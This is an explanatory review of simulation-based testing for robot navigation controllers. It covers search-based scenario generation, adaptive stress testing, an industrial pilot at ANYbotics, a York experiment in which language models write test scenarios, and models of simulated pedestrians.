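The fitness function in the thesis has a second term. At each point on the robot's path, the program adds up the distances to all the obstacles. S is the smallest of these sums, and d is the smallest distance to any single obstacle along the path. The fitness is −(S + 2d), and higher values are better. For the seed in the example, S is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 m and d is 0.7 m, so the fitness is −2.8. After round 3, it is −(0.2 + 0.2) = −0.4. Including S rewards a change that brings any obstacle closer to the path, even if the nearest one stays where it was.

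This is evolution in a loose sense, because the program keeps only one scenario at a time. MazraehKhatiri calls the algorithm "adaptive greedy". It needs few simulations, and unlike tests that vary one factor at a time, it builds each change on the changes before it. But it keeps a change only if that change brings the robot closer to an obstacle. If a controller fails only when a box has moved and a wall has turned, and neither change alone brings the robot closer, the search will discard both without testing them together.

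In the drone experiments, the seed was a flight that safely passed one building-sized obstacle, with a second too far away to affect it. Ten searches repositioned the second obstacle, and the drone's smallest distance from an obstacle fell from 3.36 m to zero. A search needed about 37 scenarios on average to reach its best result, which took about four hours at roughly six and a half minutes per scenario. The drone behaved inconsistently in the resulting scenarios. It crashed in 25% of the repeated runs and came within 1.5 m of an obstacle in 84%, so a tester who ran such a scenario only once would probably have seen no crash. MazraehKhatiri compared these scenarios with the seed but not with what random placement could have found in the same four hours, so the experiments show that the search works but not how much better it is than chance.

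### Keeping a population, and looking for the likeliest failure

A search that follows one scenario tends to find one kind of failure. AmbieGen, another open-source tool, keeps a population of scenarios instead. According to *Modelling and Search-Based Testing of Robot Controllers Using Enzymatic Numerical P Systems* (2023), it has two objectives, the power to reveal faults and diversity. Its algorithm, NSGA-II, ranks a scenario lower if another is at least as good on both objectives and better on one, rather than adding the two into one score. When the population exceeds its fixed size, the algorithm removes the lowest-ranked scenarios first.

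Suppose diversity runs from 0 to 1, and the program has to choose two of three scenarios to keep in the population. The first leaves the robot 0.1 m of clearance but resembles the others, with a diversity of 0.2. The second leaves 0.3 m and scores 0.8, and the third leaves 0.4 m and scores 0.5. The second is both more dangerous and more unusual than the third, so the program discards the third. The first is more dangerous and the second is more unusual, so the program keeps both, whereas Surrealist would have kept only the first. The program then combines and mutates the two to produce new scenarios.

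An international drone-testing competition that uses Surrealist as its baseline made a similar change in 2025, when its organisers replaced a single combined score with separate scores for failures and diversity. For that competition, AmbieGen's developers also replaced many of the slow simulations with a quick path-planning program. This saves time but favours layouts that are difficult for the planning program, and those may not be difficult for the drone. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) notes that a later tool, RIGAA, revealed more failures than AmbieGen in tests of vehicles. For robots, the improvement the paper mentions is in speed.

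Surrealist and AmbieGen both fix the scenario before the run begins. Adaptive stress testing intervenes during the run. At every time step, a program decides how the people in the simulation move and what errors the sensors make. It learns by reinforcement learning, the same method that developers use to train some controllers. The goal is also different, since the program looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states it as an optimisation problem:

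maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t), subject to s_t ∈ E

Here s is the state of the simulation at each step, a is what the program makes the people and sensors do, P is the probability of the whole sequence, and E is the set of failures, such as collisions. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) used the method to look for near-collisions between aircraft.

The application most similar to a robot moving among people is a simulated car at a pedestrian crossing. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, assumed that a pedestrian normally keeps walking at the same speed in the same direction. At each step, the program loses log(1 + M) points, where M measures how far the pedestrian's acceleration and the sensor errors depart from normal and is zero if everything is normal. If a run ends without a collision, the program loses 10,000 points, plus 1,000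 for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian. It therefore learns to cause a collision while departing from normal as little as possible.

The program found collisions in all three versions of the crossing, but only one collision was useful. In it, the pedestrian started 4 m from the centre of the car's lane and walked almost straight ahead. The car ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road, so it reacted too late. The remedy is to make the car watch the kerb as well. In the other two versions, a pedestrian turned towards the car and walked into it. Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian for these collisions and say they give the car's designers nothing to improve. They would prefer to search only for collisions that are the car's fault, but this requires a formal definition of fault.

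Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that the probability of the most likely failure also gives an upper bound for every other individual failure. The combined probability of all failures can be much higher. If the most likely collision has a probability of one in a million, a thousand other collisions could each be nearly as likely, and the total could approach one in a thousand. The bound also assumes that the search found the most likely failure and that the model of human behaviour is right, but people at a crossing or in a warehouse do not always keep walking in the same direction.

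*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports two practical problems. The method tends to find failures that no driver could avoid, and it keeps finding the same types of failure. Building knowledge of driving into the scoring reduced both problems.

Using distance to guide the search is also a limitation. A controller that freezes in open space because of a sensor fault may be far from any obstacle when the failure begins, so rewarding closeness doesn't guide the search toward it. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) found collisions at a crossing without rewarding closeness, using an algorithm designed for problems in which the reward gives little guidance. Other reinforcement-learning methods failed to find collisions in the same scenarios.

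### The pilot at ANYbotics

The Zurich company ANYbotics makes ANYmal, a four-legged robot that walks through industrial plants and looks for leaks, corrosion and faulty equipment. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025) adapted Surrealist to this robot. Khatiri wrote the thesis, and two of his four co-authors work at ANYbotics.

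The pilot lasted three months and used two experimental controllers, A and the newer B. Khatiri wrote five seeds after consulting the company's engineers. In each, the robot had to walk 10 m past a simple arrangement of obstacles: two boxes, two offset boxes, two cylinders, a straight corridor or an L-shaped corridor. A run counted as a success if the robot reached its goal in time without a collision. The other possible outcomes were a timeout and a safety stop, in which the robot's protective function predicted a collision and halted it.

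The search generated 429 tests against A from the five seeds. The team then ran B on the same tests and made 422 new tests against B. Each cell of the table gives the success rate, followed by the rate of safety stops.

| Layout | A on tests made against A | B on tests made against A | B on tests made against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two boxes | 39.2% / 40.5% | 81.1% / 5.4% | 72.5% / 12.2% |
| Offset boxes | 42.1% / 44.9% | 69.2% / 0.0% | 89.8% / 8.3% |
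| Straight corridor | 37.5% / 39.8% | 75.0% / 12.5% | 64.7% / 11.8% |
| Cylinders | 75.0% / 23.2% | 98.3% / 1.8% | 76.3% / 22.0% |
| L-shaped corridor | 23.1% / 52.9% | 48.1% / 16.4% | 34.8% / 5.6% |
| All tests | 40.3% / 42.2% | 71.2% / 7.7% | 68.3% / 11.1% |

Controller A had trouble with gaps narrower than 1.5 m, which include most ordinary doorways. Sometimes it entered a gap so riskily that the safety stop halted it. At other times it did not enter a gap that was wide enough, and ran out of time searching for another route. In one test in the L-shaped corridor, A cut the corner with 3 cm of clearance and triggered the safety stop, while B took a wider turn with 10 cm of clearance.

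A search that closes gaps can produce layouts that no robot could get through, and we would learn nothing about A from its failures in those. But B succeeded in 30.9% more of the tests than A did, so A must have failed in at least 130 or so layouts that B got through, and those failures do count against A.

The search selected difficult tests, so the 40.3% does not estimate how often A would succeed in a plant. The comparison between A and B is more informative, but it is also biased. Suppose two controllers each fail in 10% of all possible layouts, independently of each other. A search against the first could fill a suite with layouts where it fails, and the second would pass about 90% of those tests. The second would look far better, although the two are equally good.

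For this reason, B's result on the tests made against A overstates its advantage. This is clearest for walking between cylinders, where B succeeded in 98.3% of the tests made against A and needed the safety stop in 1.8%. When the search targeted B's own weaknesses, its success rate fell to 76.3% and its safety stops rose to 22.0%.

B still seems to be the better controller. It succeeded in 68.3% of the tests made against it, while A succeeded in 40.3% of the tests made against A. Khatiri and colleagues do not report running A on the tests made against B, which would have completed the comparison. Lee has also proposed a form of adaptive stress testing that searches directly for scenarios in which one system fails and another does not. Running it in both directions would show both regressions and improvements in a new version of a controller.

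Khatiri and colleagues cite the drop in B's overall success rate, from 71.2% to 68.3%, as evidence that the search adapts to each controller. But a difference of 2.9 percentage points between two suites of this size could easily be due to chance. The results for individual layouts are better evidence, because B did worse in four of the five. When each layout is weighted equally, B's success rate falls from 74.3% to 67.6%. The exception was the offset boxes, where its success rate rose by about 20 percentage points, although its safety stops also increased.

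The success and safety-stop rates do not add up to 100%. The remainder, presumably mostly timeouts, was 17.5% for A and 21.1% for B on the same tests. In the L-shaped corridor, on tests made against B, it was almost 60%. So B seems to have replaced many of A's safety stops with successes, but it also seems to have timed out slightly more often, which the safety-stop rate alone does not show.

### Six months in the company's hands

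After the pilot, the ANYbotics navigation team used the tool for six months on five of its own controllers: the current release and four candidates for the next one. A senior engineer who had not taken part in the pilot led the work, with technical support from Khatiri. The team generated tests against the current release from three of the five seeds, studied the failures, and then ran the same tests on each candidate. This is a sensible way to check whether a candidate has lost an ability the current release had. But because all the tests were generated by searching against the current release, they are better at showing that a candidate has fixed that release's weaknesses than at finding new ones.

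During this period, field tests with the real robot revealed two types of failure that the engineers had not seen before. The engineers asked Khatiri to generate tests that would reproduce these failures in simulation, so they could diagnose and fix them.

ANYbotics kept the success rates, the failures and the tests confidential, so the public evidence about the six months comes mainly from a survey of eight of the company's engineers. Three had hands-on experience with the tool, and the other five knew it from presentations and discussions. All eight watched a 14-minute video about the project before answering.

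Their opinion was very favourable:

- All eight rated the tool better or much better than manual design at finding corner cases that are hard to predict.
- Five called it effective at finding previously unknown failures, and three called it very effective.
- Four found the generated scenarios more challenging than their usual manual tests.
- Three reported a significant improvement in efficiency over existing methods. Four thought the efficiency comparable and saw the main benefit in the automation.
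- For comparing controllers, the average rating was 4.6 out of 5, higher than for their earlier manual methods.

One engineer would not release a new navigation algorithm without testing it in Surrealist. Khatiri and colleagues conclude from this that the tool has become an essential check before release, but one answer is weak evidence for that. Another engineer wanted a further phase of real-world validation to cover unforeseen interactions and the limits of the robot's onboard computer, and a separate comment also called for retesting in reality. Five of the seven respondents to a question about physical tests found the tool very valuable for deciding which to run first. These answers suggest that generated tests help engineers choose real-world tests but do not replace them.

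The survey is good evidence that a busy engineering team found the tool worth using. It is weaker evidence that the tool is better than manual design, because at least five of the eight respondents were judging something they had hardly used, if at all. One engineer commented that Surrealist had already shown every failure they had come across. That is hard to reconcile with the two new types of failure from the field tests, unless the engineer was counting the tests made afterwards to reproduce them.

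The survey is very weak evidence of safety. The engineers rated a tool that their own company had helped to develop, and nobody asked them about injuries or collisions, or compared their answers with the robot's record. All eight agreed that the tool had increased their confidence in the robot's robustness. That increase is good only if the robot has become correspondingly more robust, and the results that could show this are confidential. Khatiri and colleagues acknowledge that their findings come from a small group at a single company.

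The engineers also asked for confidence intervals on the success rates, which a later version of the system makes easier to calculate. MazraehKhatiri describes how he and the company moved the tests to a simulator that runs many robots in parallel on a graphics processor. A suite of 400 scenarios used to take more than four hours, and it now takes less than ten minutes on a laptop. Engineers can therefore run every scenario many times and report both the average collision rate and the share of scenarios with at least one collision. Suppose they run 400 scenarios 50 times each, and 40 of the scenarios each have one collision. The average collision rate is only 0.2% (40 out of 20,000 runs), but 10% of the scenarios had a collision, so the engineers have 40 layouts to look into.

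### Obstacles that stand still

The pilot's tests used only stationary boxes, cylinders and walls as obstacles, so they provide no evidence about how either controller behaves near people. The improvements that the ANYbotics engineers requested included moving obstacles, irregular shapes, stairs and more realistic sensor noise.

The results for boxes do not carry over to people, because slowing down or stopping does not always keep a robot safe when something else is moving. A robot that stops in front of a box risks at most a timeout. In Arnold and Alexander's experiment, the robot slowed down near a moving obstacle and was hit because the obstacle kept coming. A search that only rearranges boxes cannot find that failure, because the boxes never move during a run.

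The pass/fail rule would also have to change. B turned the corner with 10 cm to spare, which is enough clearance from a wall. But a person who met a robot at that distance might be startled and step the wrong way, and the danger depends on the robot's speed, which the fitness function leaves out. To test for such encounters, a generator has to include moving people and specify where they are going and how they respond to the robot.

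## Scenarios written by language models: the York experiment

An engineer has to give Surrealist a seed scenario, whereas a language model can create the layout itself. Hodge and colleagues described such a generator in October 2026. They ran the language models and the simulator on a single laptop, which keeps confidential safety data in-house and makes the method affordable for small companies.

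The robot under test is the simulated one for which a collision carries the same penalty as 2,500 movements. It starts in the middle of a circular room with numbered tiles along the wall and has to visit the tiles in ascending order. Its LiDAR has seven beams, none of which points backwards. The room always contains five obstacles, and each scenario adds between one and ten more, up to three times as wide as the fixed ones. Each scenario also sets out between one and twenty tiles. A run continues after a collision and ends when the robot reaches the last tile, visits a tile out of order or uses up 5,000 steps.

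The room contains no people, and none of the obstacles moves by itself, so the experiment, like the ANYbotics pilot, provides no evidence about encounters with people.

### One model drafts, another criticises

The prompt has four parts: a description of the room, a description of the robot, a list of requirements and a task. The requirements include the permitted numbers of obstacles and tiles, and a ban on covering the robot's starting point. In the task, Hodge and colleagues ask for four edge cases at a time and the reason each would be hard for the robot.

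The York researchers tested whether the descriptions of the room and the robot matter by leaving them out. Without the room description, the language model produced obstacles of size 4.0, above the limit of 3.0. Without the robot description, it put obstacles on the starting point.

The drafting model is Qwen3-Coder, which specialises in computer code. It writes each scenario in JSON, a text format for structured data, with coordinates and a size for every obstacle and a number and position for every tile. It also adds a name and a description of a few sentences. When Hodge and colleagues requested more than four scenarios at once, the model began to make errors such as omitting closing brackets.

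A second model, Nemotron 3, then criticises each draft against the same descriptions, and Qwen revises it. Hodge and colleagues had first let Qwen criticise its own work but noticed what they call confirmation bias. Using a different model is sensible because two models with different training are less likely to overlook the same mistake. However, Hodge and colleagues did not test the loop without the critic, so we cannot tell how much the criticism contributes.

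Ordinary software also checked the JSON before the simulator ran it. It repaired simple errors such as missing brackets and rejected invented fields and values of the wrong type. It did not check the number of obstacles, and some scenarios contained more than ten despite the instructions and the critic. Such scenarios are outside the stated operating domain, so a failure in one should not count against the controller. Hodge and colleagues recommend adding an obstacle check to the software instead of lengthening the prompt, because small models become less reliable as their prompts get longer.

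### Vary the scenario or look for a new one

The simulator runs every scenario 50 times, because the controller chooses its actions partly at random. A fixed rule then decides what the generator does next. It varies the scenario if at least one of these conditions is true:

- The robot succeeded in at most 45 of the 50 runs.
- It had more than 24 collisions over the 50 runs.
- It reached less than 75% of its targets on average.

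The program varies a scenario by returning it to Qwen with an instruction to rewrite it. Otherwise, it generates a new one by giving Qwen a list of recent descriptions and asking for a difficulty that none of them covers. The list is short because small models can take in only a limited amount of text. Each new description replaces the oldest, so Qwen may eventually repeat an idea.

The table applies the rule to the four scenarios that Hodge and colleagues describe in detail: the three with the lowest average reward and the one with the highest. The number of successes is 50 minus the timeouts and wrong targets.

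| Scenario | Successes | Timeouts | Wrong targets | Collisions | Average reward | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense cluster near the start, revised | 28 | 15 | 7 | 89 | −105.8 | Vary |
| Dense cluster near the start | 43 | 2 | 5 | 144 | −42.9 | Vary |
| Fewer obstacles near the centre | 36 | 4 | 10 | 6 | −40.2 | Vary |
| Obstacles across the direct routes | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19.6 | Look for a new one |

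In the worst scenario, the robot has to leave a dense cluster of obstacles to reach tiles numbered from 1 to 20 around the wall. It succeeded 28 times, well below the limit of 45, and collided 89 times, well above the limit of 24, so either count is enough for the rule to select the scenario. Runs averaged 3,802 steps, compared with 1,118 in the scenario with the highest reward.

This worst case appears to be a revision of the second scenario in the table. According to its description, the revision has fewer obstacles near the start, for "improving reliability and reducing crash count". Collisions fell from 144 to 89, but timeouts rose from 2 to 15. The model seems to have designed the revision as a training exercise, hard but manageable, although its task was to find failures. The prompts may have encouraged this, since the one for new scenarios requires "a different training complexity".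 Hodge and colleagues also noticed that varying a failed scenario occasionally made the goal easy to reach.

The average rewards do not fit the collision counts. In the third scenario, the robot collided only six times in 50 runs. Under the stated scoring, it would have lost less than 2 points per run for collisions, wrong targets and movements, but its average reward was −40.2. This may be because the robot loses a point at every step while it presses against an obstacle, although the program counts only one collision. Hodge and colleagues did observe that a boxed-in robot either keeps trying to escape until time runs out or pushes an obstacle out of the way.

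If this explanation is right, the collision limit in the rule can miss a robot that pushes one obstacle for a thousand steps. The limit on successes caught the third scenario, but it would not catch a scenario where the robot pushed its way through and still reached every tile.

### 512 scenarios against random placement

Hodge and colleagues began training the controller with at most two tiles and added two at each stage. They report training it on 15 million randomly generated scenarios, but the settings in their appendix stop training after 1.5 million steps. That would be enough for only about 1,300 runs as long as those in the easiest scenario in the table, so the two figures are hard to reconcile.

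The controller could also move to the next stage without mastering the current one. It needed an average reward of 6.5 points to move from the stage with up to 18 tiles to the last stage, which had up to 20. A scenario in the 18-tile stage offered about 9.5 points on average, assuming each number of tiles from 1 to 18 was equally likely.

The experiment compared three sets of 512 scenarios, with each scenario run 50 times (25,600 runs per set). Language models wrote one set, and a random number generator produced the other two. Scenarios in both random sets had 1 to 20 tiles, with 1 to 10 added obstacles in one set and 5 to 10 in the other.

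The robot succeeded in 82.0% of runs in the first random set and 79.6% in the second. In the second set, 10.9% of runs timed out and 9.4% ended at a wrong tile. Visiting a tile out of order fails the task but is not necessarily dangerous. However, Hodge and colleagues saw on screen that it often happened when the robot was getting stuck.

The robot succeeded less often and had more collisions in the scenarios written by the language models than in either random set. Hodge and colleagues conclude that their generator finds more critical scenarios than random placement does. The charts support this conclusion for these three sets.

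But this controller fails in almost one in five random runs, so ten random runs, each in a different scenario, have an 86% chance of including at least one failure. Even the average random scenario, with about 41 successes in 50 runs, meets the rule's condition for a scenario worth varying. The argument for using a language model is that it can find rare failures that random placement would miss, and this controller fails too often to test that claim well. A better test would use a controller that fails in, say, one random run in 10,000.

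### Clever layouts or crowded rooms

The generator usually chose ten obstacles and twenty tiles, the maximum of each. If every allowed number was equally likely in the random sets, their scenarios averaged 10.5 tiles, with 5.5 added obstacles in one set and 7.5 in the other. The language models' scenarios may therefore be harder because of where the models placed the obstacles and tiles, or because the scenarios contained more of them.

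The number of tiles alone could have a large effect on the success rate. Suppose the robot has a 2% chance of failing on the way to each tile, wherever the obstacles are. If the number of tiles is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 20, the robot will complete about 81% of its runs, close to the 82.0% in the first random set. If every run has 20 tiles, it will complete only about 67% (0.98^20).

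Extra obstacles also matter. Between the two random sets, the success rate fell by 2.4 points while the average number of added obstacles rose by two. The controller had trained with only five movable obstacles, all of size 1.0, so its training included nothing like a room with ten obstacles, some three times as wide. Poor performance in such rooms is a real weakness because the operating domain includes them. An engineer could have predicted it by comparing the training settings with the operating domain.

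Another result points towards crowding. Hodge and colleagues divided the length of the robot's path by the length of the shortest possible path, and this ratio was similar in all three sets. The robot travelled further in the scenarios written by the language models, but the shortest possible paths were also longer there.

There is some evidence that the layouts were clever. The generator arranged obstacles in circles, T-junctions, diamonds, arcs and lines that blocked the way, and random placement would rarely line up ten blocks into a wall. The robot also used its available movements less evenly in these layouts, which Hodge and colleagues interpret as a sign of a weakness in its learned behaviour that random scenarios don't reveal. But the robot might equally have favoured some movements because it had to take longer routes around the wall.

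A third random set, with ten obstacles and twenty tiles in every scenario, would help separate the two explanations. A stricter test would shuffle the obstacles' positions in each layout that the language models wrote, keeping the tiles and obstacle sizes unchanged. If the robot then succeeded more often, the arrangement must have mattered. If its success rate stayed the same, engineers could get equally hard tests by setting a random generator to its maximum numbers of obstacles and tiles, which takes almost no computing time. The experiment also has no comparison with evolutionary search, which Hodge and colleagues consider computationally demanding.

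The number of tiles may also explain why the typical reward was higher in the scenarios written by the language models, although the robot failed more often there. This result puzzled the researchers, who suspect that some of the revised scenarios had become too easy. But the robot earns a point for every correct tile, so it earns more by reaching 12 of 20 tiles before failing than by completing a ten-tile scenario. The reward is therefore a poor way to compare the difficulty of scenarios with different numbers of tiles.

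Random placement covered the room better. The language models tended to put obstacles along the eight compass directions from the centre, so they would tend to miss a weakness that appears only when an obstacle stands between those directions. Random placement also found one scenario with a very negative reward. Hodge and colleagues call the two methods complementary and suggest using random placement to produce many scenarios quickly, then adding edge cases from the language models. This advice is reasonable even if crowding turns out to explain much of the difference, because random placement seldom arranges obstacles in walls or rings.

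### From descriptions to triggering conditions

Each scenario's written description is also useful after the run. An engineer can see from coordinates and a collision count that the robot failed, but not what the failures have in common. In Arnold and Alexander's experiment, someone had to watch the worst runs to learn that they had three different causes.

Hodge and colleagues group failures by the scenarios' descriptions. They look for phrases that recur in the scenarios with the worst results, much as psychologists look for themes in interviews. The two worst scenarios share the phrase "dense cluster of obstacles near the agent's starting point". Both had many collisions, long paths and some timeouts, so such a cluster is a candidate triggering condition.

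The result is a short table for the safety engineer. One row links dense clusters of obstacles near the start to a robot that gets stuck or moves back and forth until time runs out. Another describes obstacles that block access to a tile so tightly that the robot has to reverse, which is dangerous because it has no rear-facing sensor. The second row is particularly useful because it connects a layout to a known hardware limit and suggests a remedy. Engineers can also use the failed scenarios to train the controller further and include the written record in a safety case.

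The grouping depends on accurate descriptions, but each description gives the intended scenario, which may differ from the one generated. The model's predictions can also be unreliable. The description of the scenario with the highest reward says that strategically placed obstacles block the most direct routes and require complex path planning, but the robot completed all 50 runs without a collision. Hodge and colleagues recommend comparing the coordinates as well as the text, which would show whether obstacles described as a "dense cluster" are actually close together.

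The evidence that the cluster is a triggering condition is also thin. The two scenarios look like a draft and its revision, so they are closer to one observation than two. To confirm the condition, engineers would need to compare the robot's failure rate across all the scenarios with a dense cluster near the start to its failure rate in equally crowded rooms without one. They could also move the same cluster to the other side of the room and rerun the test.

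The table also lists proposed causes. It gives a deadlock in the local planner as the cause of the timeouts, but a neural network controls this robot's movements, and the system as described has no local planner. Hodge and colleagues did not keep logs of the robot's actions because the files were too large, so they could not trace what it did before it got stuck. They plan to collect the logs in future work. Until then, the proposed causes are guesses, though the method can still suggest where the robot fails.

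### Failures that no robot could avoid

Like the search in the ANYbotics pilot, the York generator may produce layouts that no robot could get through. If obstacles enclose the robot, for example, the rule will select the scenario for further variation.

Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025) describe a check for this problem in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*. Their tool, AIProbe, gives each task to both the system under test and an independent planner with the same possible actions. If only the planner succeeds, the system is at fault. If no solution exists, the scenario is at fault.

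Checking whether a scenario can be solved can change the meaning of a failure count. In one of AIProbe's test environments, an agent has to cross a grid without stepping on lava. AIProbe generated 10,000 layouts, spread evenly across the range of each parameter, and the agent failed in about 6,800 of them. All of those layouts were impossible to solve, and the agent made no mistakes in the remaining 3,200 or so.

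Mehta and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, write 10,000 layouts in which the agent was likely to fail. The agent failed in 8,793 of them, about 2,000 more than in the evenly spread set. The additional failures probably came from additional impossible layouts, because the agent had solved every solvable layout in the evenly spread set. GPT-4o was still the better generator by the usual measure, which is the number of failures.

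Their results in other environments were mixed. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, GPT-4o's scenarios produced nearly 4,900 failures and the evenly spread ones fewer than 500, but GPT-4o's covered only about an eightieth as much of the space. In a task where three agents had to reach three landmarks without colliding, the two sets produced 137 and 139 failures, respectively. A language model may concentrate its scenarios where failures are common, as the York generator seems to have done, but it doesn't do so reliably.

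AIProbe's planner needs a simulator in which the same actions always have the same result, and in one environment it ran out of time on about 7,700 of 10,000 scenarios. The York arena should be easier to check because nothing in it moves by itself. An ordinary path planner could check that the robot can reach every tile through gaps wide enough for it, and the program could discard any scenario that fails this check.

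### What other generators add

The York models generate difficulties from general knowledge and the descriptions in the prompt. *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, by Duvvuru, Zhang and colleagues (2025), describes a system that also uses records of real accidents. Before its language model writes a test for a drone, the system retrieves relevant cases from about 200 incidents collected from British accident investigations, a NASA reporting system and Wikipedia. Real incidents can include events that a tester would not think of. In one example from the paper, a drone was following a person on an electric scooter when a dog crossed the path. The drone followed the dog instead and crashed into a tree.

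In this system, a person reviews each scenario before other models turn it into files for the simulator. Software then checks the numbers against fixed limits, such as a maximum altitude of 400 feet. A similar check would have caught the York scenarios with too many obstacles. Human review takes time, which Hodge and colleagues avoid by automating the whole loop. However, a reviewer might have noticed that a revision was meant to reduce crashes. A drawback of using past accidents is that it steers the model towards kinds of failure already recorded.

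Some tools make scenarios easier to build but do not search for failures. *IR-SIM* (2026), a lightweight navigation simulator, comes with instructions that help language models create and modify scenarios in a compact format, so they have less code to write. *SocRATES* (2024) starts from a user's notes on the place, the robot's task and the social setting, such as a quiet old people's home. A language model expands these notes into a scenario with pedestrians and describes how the robot should behave. The run is then judged against that description. This would save engineers from writing a pass/fail rule for every social situation, but if the model's description of good behaviour is wrong, the verdict will be wrong too.

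The York arena's main omission is people. *GROVE* (Nguyen, Shcherbyna and colleagues, 2026) generates simulated people from text. A user might ask for seven people queuing at a hospital reception and five more at the pharmacy. A language model writes a set of behaviours for each person, and a path planner finds routes that avoid walls. The simulated people can also adjust their movements to the robot.

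Nguyen and colleagues had GPT-5 rate screenshots of the scenes for realism and how well they matched the request. Their queues scored 6.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.6 and 4.4 for two earlier methods. The evaluation did not count robot failures. GROVE can put a robot into a crowded hospital, but the user still has to think of the situation that will cause trouble. Wu and colleagues combine the two tasks by having a model invent human behaviour that is likely to make the robot break its requirements.

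## Experiments with simulated people

Unlike a box, a simulated person needs instructions for every step of the run. These specify where the person is trying to go and how they avoid walls, other people and the robot on the way. The avoidance behaviour strongly affects the result, because a simulated person who always steps aside can make an unsafe controller look safe.

### How a simulated person moves

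Many simulators build on the social force model. In 1995, Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, proposed calculating a pedestrian's movement as if forces were pushing them towards their goal and away from people and walls. Each force represents a motive, such as wanting to keep clear of a stranger. The person's acceleration is the sum

(v₀u − v)/τ + repulsion from people + repulsion from walls + attractions + random variation

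Here v is the person's current velocity, v₀ is their desired walking speed, u is the direction of their goal, and τ is roughly how long they take to get back to that speed. In Helbing and Molnár's simulations, the average desired speed was 1.34 m/s and τ was 0.5 s. A stationary pedestrian r metres away repels the person with an acceleration of 7 × exp(−r/0.3) m/s².

Suppose a person walks straight towards a stationary robot, and the simulator treats the robot as another pedestrian. The repulsion is less than 0.01 m/s² at 2 m, but it rises to 0.25 m/s² at 1 m and 1.3 m/s² at 0.5 m, so the person slows down. As they slow, the first term pushes them forward harder, reaching 1.34 ÷ 0.5 = 2.68 m/s² when they have stopped. The two forces balance when the centres of the person and robot are r = 0.29 m apart, so if the robot were 0.6 m wide, the person would be standing partly inside it.

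In practice, a slight sideways offset is enough to push the simulated person round the robot, and developers can change the settings or give the person a solid body. Still, a tester who doesn't know the distance at which the person is set to give way cannot tell how much of a near miss is due to the robot's controller.

Testers can also set how aware the simulated person is of the robot. Helbing and Molnár gave anything outside a 200° field of view half its normal influence, so the person partly avoids a robot approaching from behind, even if they could not have noticed it. Their formula also doesn't account for a shelf blocking the view. Simulating a person who steps in front of the robot because they haven't seen it requires a different rule.

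The evidence for Helbing and Molnár's social force model comes mainly from crowds. In simulation, pedestrians going the same way formed lanes, and two groups at a narrow door took turns passing through, as real crowds do. These results are weak evidence of how one person will react to a robot. Helbing and Molnár limited the model to familiar situations in which people react automatically, and a first encounter with a robot is unfamiliar. In the recordings of *PeRoI* (2025), real pedestrians avoided moving robots more strongly than stationary ones, and their responses varied with the type of robot.

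Pérez-Higueras, Otero and colleagues (2023), in *HuNavSim*, added individual reactions to the social force model by using behaviour trees. A behaviour tree is a branching set of checks and actions that the program goes through again at every step. For a curious person, the program checks whether the robot is in sight and whether the person's interest has run out, then chooses between approaching the robot and walking on. HuNavSim offers six reactions:

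- A regular person treats the robot as another pedestrian.
- An impassive person treats it as an obstacle.
- A surprised person stops and looks at it.
- A curious person approaches it slowly and loses interest after 30 seconds.
- A scared person keeps far away, with an extra repulsive force and a lower top speed.
- A threatening person walks in front of it to block its path and gives up after 40 seconds.

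Developers can add behaviours that the standard trees do not include. *SocRATES*, for example, needed people who could gesture and recognise gestures. Other simulators, such as *NavIsaacLab* (2026), replace the formula with a pretrained model of pedestrian motion.

Pérez-Higueras and colleagues tried three local planners in a room where two regular people walked towards the robot, with ten runs for each planner. One of them, an ordinary Nav2 planner with no special rules for people, finished every run without a collision. But it turned by only 0.47 radians (27°) in total, compared with 1.89 radians (108°) for each of the other two. The forces from walls and obstacles on the people added up to 8.14 in its runs, compared with 0.13 and 0.81 for the other two. The robot seems to have driven nearly straight on while the people squeezed past along the walls, so it avoided collisions partly because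 the simulated people moved out of its way.

The simulation may overstate how well one of the other planners performs, for a different reason. That planner predicts people's movements with the social force model, and the simulator uses the same model to move them, so real people would be harder to predict.

### People with beliefs and goals

In *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software*, Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016) used belief-desire-intention agents to generate human actions. Each agent is a program with beliefs (information about its surroundings), desires (goals) and intentions (plans chosen to reach those goals). A new belief can trigger a plan, which may send a belief to another agent and trigger a plan there.

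In the first case study, a robot hands a person four table legs, one at a time. The person asks for a leg and then signals that they are ready to take it. The robot should let go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand near it and is holding it. The person can also get bored and leave. In the second, a robot helps someone with limited mobility in a flat by bringing food, clearing the table, and checking the fridge door and the taps, while a small dog wanders about.

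To make a test, Araiza-Illan and colleagues modelled the person, the sensors and the robot's code as agents. They added another agent that sends out a chosen set of beliefs, for example that the person should request two table legs and then get bored. They ran the agents, recorded the resulting plans and kept only the person's actions. These actions, with exact values filled in at random, became a test of the real robot code in a simulator. The table task had 38 possible beliefs, so there were 2^38, or about 275 billion, possible sets. The researchers restricted the sets by hand and produced 131 sequences of actions.

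They compared this method with model checking, in which software exhaustively explores a formal model of the task. An engineer writes a logical statement, such as "the robot reaches the table within a minute", and the model checker returns a sequence of events that makes it true. The table task needed 91 handwritten statements. A third method strung human actions together at random. Each method supplied 160 tests of the table task.

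| Table task | Random | Model checking | Belief-desire-intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of human and robot actions reached (of 14) | 11 | 14 | 14 |
| Requirements violated in at least one test (of 6) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Tests in which the robot closed its hand with the person too close | 31 | 2 | 4 |
| Time to build the model | – | about 10.5 hours | about 6 hours |

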